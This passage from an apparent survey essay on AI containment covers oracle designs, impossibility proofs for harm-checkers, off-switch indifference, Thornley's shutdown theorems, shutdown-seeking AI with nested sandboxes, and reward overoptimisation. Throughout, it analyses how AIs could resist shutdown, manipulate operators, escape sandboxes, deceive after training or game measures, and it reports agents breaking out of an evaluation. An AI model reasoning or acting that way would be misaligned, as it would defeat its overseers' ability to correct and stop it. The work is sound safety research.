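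All of this assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system and that it cares only about its reward for the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke are deliberately pessimistic about how clever the oracle is, but the second assumption is optimistic about its motives. Training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will value the reward. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large model might pursue the intended objective during training and a different one once people start using it. An oracle that had come to care about the outside world could use its answers to change that world, even with no reward for doing so.

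### The fixed-list oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies less on the oracle's motives. People write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release. The oracle picks one, people read it and act on it, and the oracle gets a reward based on the outcome. The episode then ends. It matters that the oracle doesn't care about later episodes, because a long enough series of harmless answers, even just yeses and noes, can spell out any message.

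Suppose the list names 32 companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, people rank the companies by performance. If the oracle's choice came in place r out of n, its reward is

(n − r)/(n − 1).

The oracle earns 1 for picking the best company, about 0.97 for the runner-up, and nothing for the worst. It can't attach an explanation, offer, or threat to its choice.

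It also can't give an answer that people haven't already thought of. A choice from 32 options carries five bits of information (2⁵ = 32), while even a short paragraph carries hundreds. An oracle like this could pick the most promising of 32 drugs that chemists have already designed, but it couldn't describe a better one.

The share example also has a problem, since people always read the answer. If the oracle's announcement adds 5% to the price of any share it names, and the best share would otherwise have beaten the worst by 3%, then any share it names will perform best and the forecast is useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave no answer. Other questions are hard to score. If people fund only the research project that the oracle recommends, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest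 also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results.

Combining short, safe answers into a longer one can be unsafe. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check the first half and end that oracle's episode before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a message that gets them both released.

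Someone also has to make sure that every answer on the list is safe. Suppose that one research proposal in a thousand hides a serious danger that reviewers miss. A list of 32 proposals then has about a 3% chance of including a dangerous one. A random pick from the list would be dangerous one time in a thousand, but a hostile oracle would choose a dangerous proposal whenever the list contained one, so its choice could be up to 32 times as risky. If the list had a million proposals, the oracle would almost certainly find a dangerous one.

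### A proof that no program can recognise every harmful program

These oracles give up a lot of usefulness because nobody can be sure what they would do with more freedom. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can write a guard that examines any program before it runs, blocks every program that would harm people and lets all others run. Such a guard would be better than confining an AI to answering questions, because people could test the AI in its box and let it act whenever acting was safe.

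Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program may not settle it, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the problem in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that takes any program's code and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If the result is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, Halt's result will be wrong either way, so Halt can't exist.

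Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that someone has written another program, Harm, which takes any program with its input and correctly answers whether running it will harm people. They show that Harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I, and suppose we want to know whether T stops on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and afterwards does something that certainly harms people.
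3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm harms nobody.
4. Without running HaltHarm, ask Harm about it. If Harm answers yes, T stops, and if it answers no, T runs for ever.

This would work for every T and every I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist either.

For example, let T be a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. To judge the matching HaltHarm in 1990, a guard would have had to determine whether the theorem was true, which mathematicians had been unable to do for about 350 years.

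To conclude from this theorem that a superintelligence cannot be contained, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to run any program, and that at least one of the things it can do harms people. They also point out that the same limit applies to questions other than harm, because Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. So, they argue, we may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

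### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, so we now know that the HaltHarm program in the example is harmless. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made the same point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), after newspapers reported the result. They compared the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

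Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to show how hard such problems are, but people have since solved its five-state case. In one version, the problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with n internal states can run before it stops, not counting machines that never stop. No program can work this out for every n. In 2021 the five-state case was still open because about 40 machines remained unsolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. But this took a large online collaboration, and the machines were tiny. One six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping, and a modern AI is vastly more complicated than that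 machine.

A guard can also block programs whenever their safety is uncertain. Alfonseca and colleagues count an AI as containable only if people can stop it when it would do harm and let it run when it wouldn't. No guard can do both in every case, but a guard that blocks everything never lets a harmful program through. A more useful guard would run a program only if someone supplied a proof that it was safe. It would block many harmless programs that nobody could prove safe, but people might well accept that to avoid extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, also acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the impossibility proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

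Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say that formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, works only for narrow kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change would need far more freedom than those programs have. CSER answers that an AI able to run any program would not necessarily run arbitrary ones. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program step by step, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose.

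CSER seems right about the logic, but it also accepts that the effects of a complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice. This is probably the bigger obstacle. To prove that a program is safe, engineers first need an exact definition of safety. They can define when two trains are on the same stretch of track, but nobody has defined harm to humanity nearly as precisely.

Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. For example, people open phone apps without worrying that this will start a nuclear war, though nobody has shown that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. Their doubt seems fair, since phone apps don't search for ways around the people who use them.

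Melo and colleagues want to make checking easier by building AI systems only from parts that people have proved sound and that always stop. One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. In principle, people could check its output for every possible input, but in practice there are too many inputs. An input of 300 bits, about 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. They say the main difficulty is writing the checking program, because someone has to express human values in a form that a program can apply.

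An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes what happens when a language model runs in a loop as an agent. Each pass still stops, but the loop might not, and a series of outputs can be harmful even if the judge would approve each one separately. Limiting the number of steps makes the loop stop, so it is possible in principle to check the whole system. The paper acknowledges, however, that being able to check an AI doesn't make it aligned.

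Self-improvement makes checking even harder, because a proof about an AI's current program may not hold after the program changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no program can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive an AI's next change to itself. He concludes that people can have a lasting guarantee only for an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing. This goes further than his theorem, which rules out only a program that works in every case. For example, if a filter that the AI can't alter lets through only answers on a fixed list, the answers will still come from that list however often the AI rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the theorem doesn't apply if the AI may make only a small set of approved changes, though it would then have less room to improve.

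*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* makes a similar argument, using results by Gödel and Turing to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI will sometimes behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can still have firm limits. For example, a strong chess program makes only legal moves, even though few people can predict which one it will choose.

The fixed list limits the AI because it is part of the AI's surroundings, not its code. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, argue that the impossibility proofs don't apply to such measures, and they recommend keeping security hardware physically separate from the main processor. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues itself relies on such a measure, because HaltHarm has to run T in isolation. Otherwise, T might hurt someone before it stopped. Alfonseca and colleagues also have to assume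 that the AI has some harmful act available, and an oracle with a short enough list may have none. In that case, nobody needs to predict what it will do, and a timer can switch it off if it never answers.

Confining an AI to answering questions works only if the box holds, and real boxes have faults, as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's evaluation in 2026 demonstrated. People also have to keep using the box. A short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent that carries out its own answers, and a company whose staff read and approve every answer will be slower than a rival that skips this step. A confined AI of this kind, called an oracle, could be useful scaffolding for a project that accepts the delay, but it can't protect anyone from an AI that somebody else builds without a box.

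## Off switches the AI has no reason to resist

An AI that acts in the world, instead of choosing answers from a list, needs some other safeguard, and the obvious one is an off switch. But if the argument from instrumental convergence is right, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against people. This doesn't make the AI behave, because it could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thought would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligence.

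His remedy was to make the AI indifferent. This requires less than Yudkowsky's counter did, since the AI doesn't have to want the safeguard, only to have no reason to resist it.

### Compensating the AI for shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) worked out the idea in detail. It describes a corrigible AI as one that accepts correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage. Such an AI also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other AIs. The paper uses a shutdown button as a small test case.

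Programmers might try to get this behaviour by penalising the AI whenever it deceives them or blocks the button. Soares and colleagues rejected this approach because an AI that still had something to gain from misleading people would look for a method that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They compared penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an AI that never had a reason to look for a way round.

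The model has three steps. The AI takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. N is the AI's score for its ordinary task, and S is its score for shutting down properly. The simplest design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects 10 from its task. If shutting down is worth only 1, the AI will give up some of the 10 to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 100, the AI might do harm on purpose to get people to press it. The two values have to match, but they won't match for long, because the score the AI expects from its task changes as it works. If it wins the lottery halfway through, for example, it has more to lose by shutting down.

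Compensation keeps them equal. If someone presses the button, the AI's score is S + f(a), where a is the action it took at the start and

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E means the expected value, and the vertical line means "given". The first term gives the AI what it would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts what it expects to get for shutting down. In the example, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press leaves the AI with 1 + 9 = 10, the same as carrying on. If it wins the lottery and now expects 50 from carrying on, f rises to 49.

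Once someone has pressed the button, the AI cannot change f, so it can raise its score only by shutting down properly. Before that, it won't sacrifice any of its score to make a press more or less likely. Tampering with the button nearly always uses up time or other resources, so the AI does better to leave it alone.

### How an indifferent AI goes wrong

Soares and colleagues proved that, until someone presses its off switch, this AI acts exactly as if nobody ever will. It therefore won't use any resources to keep the switch working, just as someone certain that their house will never catch fire wouldn't buy a smoke alarm.

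Suppose an indifferent AI writes the software for the machines on a building site, and it would lose 0.1 of its 10 points by making them stop when someone presses the button. If it adds this feature, it expects 9.9 points whether or not anyone presses the button. If it doesn't, it expects 10 either way, because the compensation makes up for however badly the shutdown goes. So it builds machines that keep running after it has shut down. *Human Control* (2023) rightly counts an AI as shut down only if any subagents (other AIs that work for it) have shut down too, but the indifferent AI has no reason to meet that definition.

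The AI may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI expects 10 if there is no press. The compensation gives it the same amount after a press, so it now expects 10 however the coin lands.

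The arm is harmless, but an AI that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button for it. If people tended to press the button after something the AI considered very good news, the AI would also have a reason to change the people.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the problem with bad news. They thought the building site problem was harder, because the compensation that makes the AI indifferent also makes it careless. Armstrong's variant avoids that fault, but his AI still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

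Shutting down is also hard to define. An AI that dropped the controls of all its machinery at once could hurt people nearby. If it had to take down a half-finished building first, parts of the AI would need to keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution yet, and that perhaps no simple combination of N and S would provide one.

### The off-switch game

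An indifferent AI gains nothing from a working off switch, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that does. It tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is, so it treats the human's decisions as evidence. If the human switches it off, its plan was probably bad, whereas it would learn nothing about the plan if lightning cut the power.

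The AI has a plan that is worth U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. It can carry out the plan without asking. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to let it go ahead. A rational human who knows U will allow the plan if U is positive and switch the AI off if U is negative, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is worth the plan's average value with every bad case counted as 0. Acting without asking is worth E[U], the average with the bad cases counted in full. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could turn out good or bad.

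For example, suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth −2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20) and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 (0.6 × 10), because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad. An AI whose goal is to do what is best for the human will leave the switch alone and wait.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that the plan is good, and the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Acting is now worth 9.7 (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20), while waiting is worth only 8.89 (0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 20), so acting is better than deferring to the human. She would wrongly stop a good plan 9.9% of the time and rightly stop a bad one 0.9% of the time. At this error rate, waiting is better than acting only if the AI puts the chance of a good plan below about 95%.

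Sometimes the AI should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't stop whenever the toddler hits a big red button. The danger is that the AI decides for itself which people are as unfit to use the switch as a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about an AI that is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

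Making the AI very unsure of everything doesn't solve this, because an AI with no idea what people want can't tell which plans are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes the AI more willing to wait but, past a certain point, less useful. This loss is larger when the AI has more plans to choose from.

The human may also know less than the AI about the plan, or know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that, in this case, giving either side more information can make the AI wait more or less. So a company can't assume that showing its staff more of what the AI sees will make the AI more likely to let them decide.

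### Uncertainty about the wrong things

The off-switch game protects people only if the AI thinks its plan might be worse than being switched off. Suppose a design mistake leads the AI to believe that its plan is worth between 5 and 15, when the true value is −1,000. The AI is uncertain, but every value it considers possible is positive, so max(U, 0) always equals U. Waiting is then worth no more than acting, and it is worth less if the human might stop the plan by mistake. If she reaches for the switch, the AI will conclude that she is wrong, because it has ruled out the possibility that its plan is harmful.

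Soares and colleagues had described a case like this a year earlier. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and plan that if it does anything alarming, they will tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI doesn't know what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. When they try to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it resists, because it is unsure only about which drug to use and not about whether satisfaction is the aim.

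Programmers would therefore have to make sure the AI takes seriously every way its goals could be badly wrong, including ways they haven't thought of. This is probably easier than getting the goals right, since a vague doubt might be enough. But a mistake here is hard to correct, because the AI will treat attempts to correct it as human error.

Even the right kind of uncertainty may not last. An AI that starts out 60% sure of its plans could become 99% sure by learning from people's decisions, and by then it may have stopped deferring. In the game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what she wants elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. This kind of off switch therefore suits scaffolding better than prevention, because the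 AI is most willing to defer while it still has a lot to learn.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how general the difficulty is. He wants an AI that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Soares and colleagues had studied AIs that maximise a numerical score, and Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of AIs.

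In the first theorem, the AI can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the chance of a press. The theorem assumes six things about the AI:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the results.
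- If it likes two prospects equally, it doesn't mind which of them gets more of the probability.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it also prefers a better chance of getting it.

Thornley proves that an AI like this will reliably try to prevent a press if it even slightly prefers to stay on, and will reliably try to cause one if it even slightly prefers to shut down. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the AI, shutting down is worth 8, and there is a 50% chance of a press if it leaves the button alone. Its expected value is then 9, which it can raise to 9.8 by cutting the chance of a press to 10%.

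An AI with no preference either way would leave the button alone, but the second theorem suggests that such cases are rare. It also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, the AI either prefers one or likes them equally. Thornley imagines an AI whose job is to discover facts. It might have a short run or a long one and find 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. So if it likes a short run with three facts as much as a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three to that short run. Thornley shows that it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the rest, it prefers one of the runs, so it cares whether the button is pressed.

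The third theorem shows that the AI will make sacrifices to control the button. Suppose the fact-finder is reasonably patient, so it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down tonight or runs through tomorrow without finding anything. It will give up today's 50 facts if that keeps it running tomorrow. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. Developers could train an impatient AI, but it would be bad at any job that takes planning.

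### Training an AI to leave the button alone

The third of the six assumptions looks the easiest to break, since developers could train the AI to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An AI could keep people from using the button in many ways, and training it to avoid some of them may not teach it to avoid the rest. The dislike may also be too weak, lasting throughout training but giving way when the AI has a chance to achieve far more than ever before.

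Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. A request to shut down gives the AI evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an AI with any respect for people's wishes will also mind disobeying them. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog sometimes disobeys him but "will not eat me", he writes, and an AI likewise needn't be perfectly aligned for shutdown requests to work.

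He also thinks that training carries over to new situations better than pessimists assume. Discussing a different theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, he points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. In shutdown tests in 2025 and 2026, language models usually stopped when people clearly told them to, though none of the seven tested in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) did so every time.

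Thorstad seems right about a roughly decent AI. But an AI that gives people's wishes little weight and can foresee being asked to shut down has a reason to disable the off switch first.

### An AI that doesn't care how long it runs

The theorems' conclusion may not hold for an AI that breaks one of their assumptions, which suggests a way around the problem. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an AI with incomplete preferences. It has preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the AI, from start to shutdown.

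Having no preference between two things is different from liking them equally. Someone who likes pistachio and mint ice cream exactly equally should choose the mint if adding chocolate chips makes it better. But many people who might choose either pistachio or mint might still choose either if the mint had chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an AI has a preference between two options if it always chooses the same one, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

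Thornley's example of a misaligned AI is one that wants paperclips. When two options would keep it running for the same length of time, it always picks the one with more paperclips. If one option would keep it running longer, it picks at random, however many paperclips the longer option would bring. Thornley argues that people could safely switch off even this AI. The proposal doesn't depend on the AI's other goals being good, which is a large advantage in a fail-safe.

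Most real choices involve chance. For these, Thornley proves that the AI, if it also meets some further conditions, ignores its effect on how long it will run. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues give the example of an AI drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with a draft that scores 9. It could spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, but the draft would then score only 3 or 8. An AI that maximises its expected score would do this, because the average rises from 6 to 6.5. An AI of Thornley's kind compares 3 with 4 and 8 with 9, finds that the draft would be worse whether it shuts down early or late, and leaves the odds alone.

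To train an AI like this, developers reduce its reward each time it repeats an earlier choice of length, and don't let it remember those choices. It then does best by choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues trained two small language models this way and asked them questions like the one about the speech. The average probability of paying to delay shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for one model and from 42% to 23% for the other. The share of questions on which paying was the more likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

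This is promising because the training questions involved no chance, so the models had to apply what they had learned to a new kind of problem. But they were choosing between two options about an imaginary speech, which is very different from being a capable agent with a real opportunity to stay switched on.

One worry is that an AI with incomplete preferences could be led into bad trades. Someone with a mint-chip ice cream might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, ending up worse off. An AI that noticed this risk might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself, and then it would care about shutdown after all. Thornley replies that it could protect itself by sticking to a plan, such as never accepting plain mint after giving up mint-chip. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but his proposal only requires the AI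 to behave like this, whether or not it is rational.

Thorstad's main complaint is that such an AI performs worse than it could. In one of the training questions, a policy memo can score at most 7 by the normal deadline and 10 with extra time. An ideal AI of this kind asks for extra time in only half of cases, so it averages 8.5 instead of 10. It would still choose at random however much more it could achieve with a longer run. Cullen and colleagues hope that in ordinary use, where the AI can usually only shift the odds of a longer run, it will simply get on with its work. Even so, the AI with the speech gives up half a point, and there will be jobs where the people paying for it want it to run longer.

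Thornley also sets aside the rest of corrigibility. A paperclip AI that doesn't care when it shuts down still wants to make as many paperclips as possible before then, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goals. People would have to switch it off and build a new one to get an AI with different goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the proposal with the off-switch game, so that the AI is also unsure what people want. This might help people correct the AI, but it brings back the problem of making the AI unsure about the right things.

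### An AI that wants to shut down

The opposite approach is to make shutdown the AI's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early design by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, in which the AI's score is negative while it runs and zero once it shuts down. The AI therefore shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend a version in which people keep the off switch out of the AI's reach and offer it access in return for completing tasks. If the AI becomes able to escape human control, it uses that ability to shut itself down, so its goal acts as a tripwire. The AI has no reason to avoid this tripwire, as it might an ordinary one, because setting it off achieves its goal.

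Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea in more detail. A safety valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high, and he wants something similar for an AI whose abilities get too great. His design has two sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, one inside the other:

1. The AI works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text.
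2. Its first goal is to shut down. If it can't, its second goal is to be helpful.
3. The programmers make the inner sandbox weak on purpose, so that any AI with dangerous abilities can break out of it.
4. Between the inner sandbox and a much stronger outer one, they put a button that shuts the AI down immediately.

An AI too weak to reach its shutdown button gives up and gets on with its work, while a dangerously capable one breaks out and presses it. The programmers need a separate route to shutdown for each dangerous ability. If they are worried about the AI gaining free access to the internet, they can set up a web page that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits, and tell it the address. If they are worried about it manipulating people, they can set it puzzles about what people think and feel, and open the inner sandbox when it solves them.

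### Objections to shutdown as a goal

Soares and colleagues had already raised the most obvious objection. An AI that wants to be switched off, and can't do it alone, has a reason to frighten or threaten people until they do it. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious. Conitzer's design deals with it by giving the AI an easier way to get switched off, since solving the puzzles should take less skill than manipulating its operators. But the programmers have to judge the difficulty correctly, because an AI that learned to manipulate people before it could solve the puzzles would still have a reason to manipulate them.

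The AI might also want to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer worries that, before shutting down, it could launch other powerful AIs to check that the shutdown had worked, or make major changes to the world so that its plan couldn't fail. By the same logic, it might act against anyone who could switch it on again.

Conitzer suggests telling the AI to shut down quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible, though he acknowledges that this is hard to specify. If the AI's only goal is to press the button, it may find a way to stay on and keep pressing it to be sure. If its only goal is to be off, it may achieve that in some terrible way, such as blowing up the world. He therefore suggests making the goal to press the button and shut down as a result. An AI with that goal has succeeded as soon as it shuts down, so a later restart should matter less to it.

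More strangely, the AI might work out that other AIs are in the same position and reason as it does. It might then decide to help them shut down before shutting itself down, because it would want them to do the same for it. Conitzer thinks programmers could probably rule this out by specifying that each AI must shut down without help from other AIs, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

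A more ordinary risk is that the AI doesn't have the goal people tried to give it. If training taught it to finish every task, it may put off shutting down until it has done as much as possible towards its second goal, changing a great deal in the world along the way. The proposal depends on the AI wanting to shut down, and nobody can yet check that it does. But wanting to shut down is much simpler than wanting what is good for people, so training may be more likely to produce it.

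An AI might work well for years, and people might come to depend on it, before it finds a way out and switches itself off. To avoid this, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

He also sets out what would have to be true for the design to guarantee safety:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
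- People will test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI will break out and press the button immediately.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous AI. Suppose, to simplify, that ability is a single number, and that an AI can break out at 40 and becomes dangerous at 60. A developer whose models go from 35 to 50 gets a warning, but one whose models go from 35 to 70 doesn't, so the design is little help in a hard takeoff. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and presents them as a list of what could go wrong. He also points out that an imperfect design can still be worth adding to other safeguards, because one ability might lead an AI to shut itself down before it develops another that nobody had thought of.

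The last assumption may be the hardest to meet because it depends on how people behave. When a new model switches itself off, its developers will have spent a great deal of money on something that doesn't work. They could stop and find out why, or they could strengthen the inner sandbox a little and switch the model back on. Conitzer fears that rival developers would keep strengthening the sandbox until they had an AI that was dangerous but still couldn't reach its off switch.

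## Limiting how hard an AI optimises

Conitzer's safety valve lets an AI search as hard as it can and relies on the search ending at an off switch. Other researchers would rather limit how hard the AI searches. They worry that a fixed safeguard that works well against a weak optimiser can fail against a strong one, because a stronger search finds plans that nobody thought to forbid.

### Banning one bad plan after another

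*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that and it switches to cocaine. They ban every known drug, and it plans to invent a new one. After several more bans it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. Later, once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

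Each ban removes the best-scoring plan without changing why it scored well. Suppose the AI gives the heroin plan a score of 100, a slightly different plan 99.9, and honest chores 20. If a ban covers the first plan but not the second, the AI loses only 0.1 by switching. The AI therefore tends to move to the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

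An AI gets around a ban by switching to a similar plan only if it chooses plans by their results, it has more options than people can check, and people can't tell it exactly what they value. A noughts-and-crosses program that may not play in the centre can't find a loophole, because there are only eight other squares and none is equivalent to the centre. The AI's situation is more like tax law, where people who lose one tax shelter often move their money to a very similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* reports that Lenat's program Eurisko did much the same in a naval wargame when the rules changed.

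The same post discusses whether an AI could learn from examples of bans and infer others, even quite different ones such as not imprisoning small children. GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours suggests that language models can already do some of this. But an AI that learns from people's reactions might learn to manipulate those people instead. Arbital advises listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. The fixed-list oracle is based on the same idea and has the same drawback, which is that the AI can't use a good plan that nobody has approved.

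In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that adding penalties to a badly specified goal "looks totally doomed". He therefore doubted that sensible developers would build such an AI, and he saw the problem as a reason not to give an AI an explicit goal to maximise. The article's writer suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximise something.

### Goodhart's law in language models

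Even a goal that nobody has patched can fail in this way. A call centre manager who rewards staff for short calls may at first get less idle chat, as intended. If the manager pushes harder for short calls, staff start hanging up on customers with difficult problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one experiment, a language model wrote many answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the one that a small reward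 model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large reward model's scores for the selected answers first rose and then fell.

The gain in quality followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers differ from those the language model would usually give. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers then improves quality by 0.83, and choosing the best of about 150 improves it by 1, the maximum. With 60,000 answers the gain is down to 0.66, and with about 24 million it is gone. These values of α and β are invented, but Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

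Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then half of any increase in score is real, so quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, high scores must come from something that makes answers worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. Noise matters first. Next, raising the measure fails to raise the target, then the link between them breaks down in extreme cases, and finally an adversary games the measure. An AI's own search can become that adversary, but only once it is powerful enough, so tests on a weaker system may give no warning.

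More human feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much a model can improve from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In the simplest case, where every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}),

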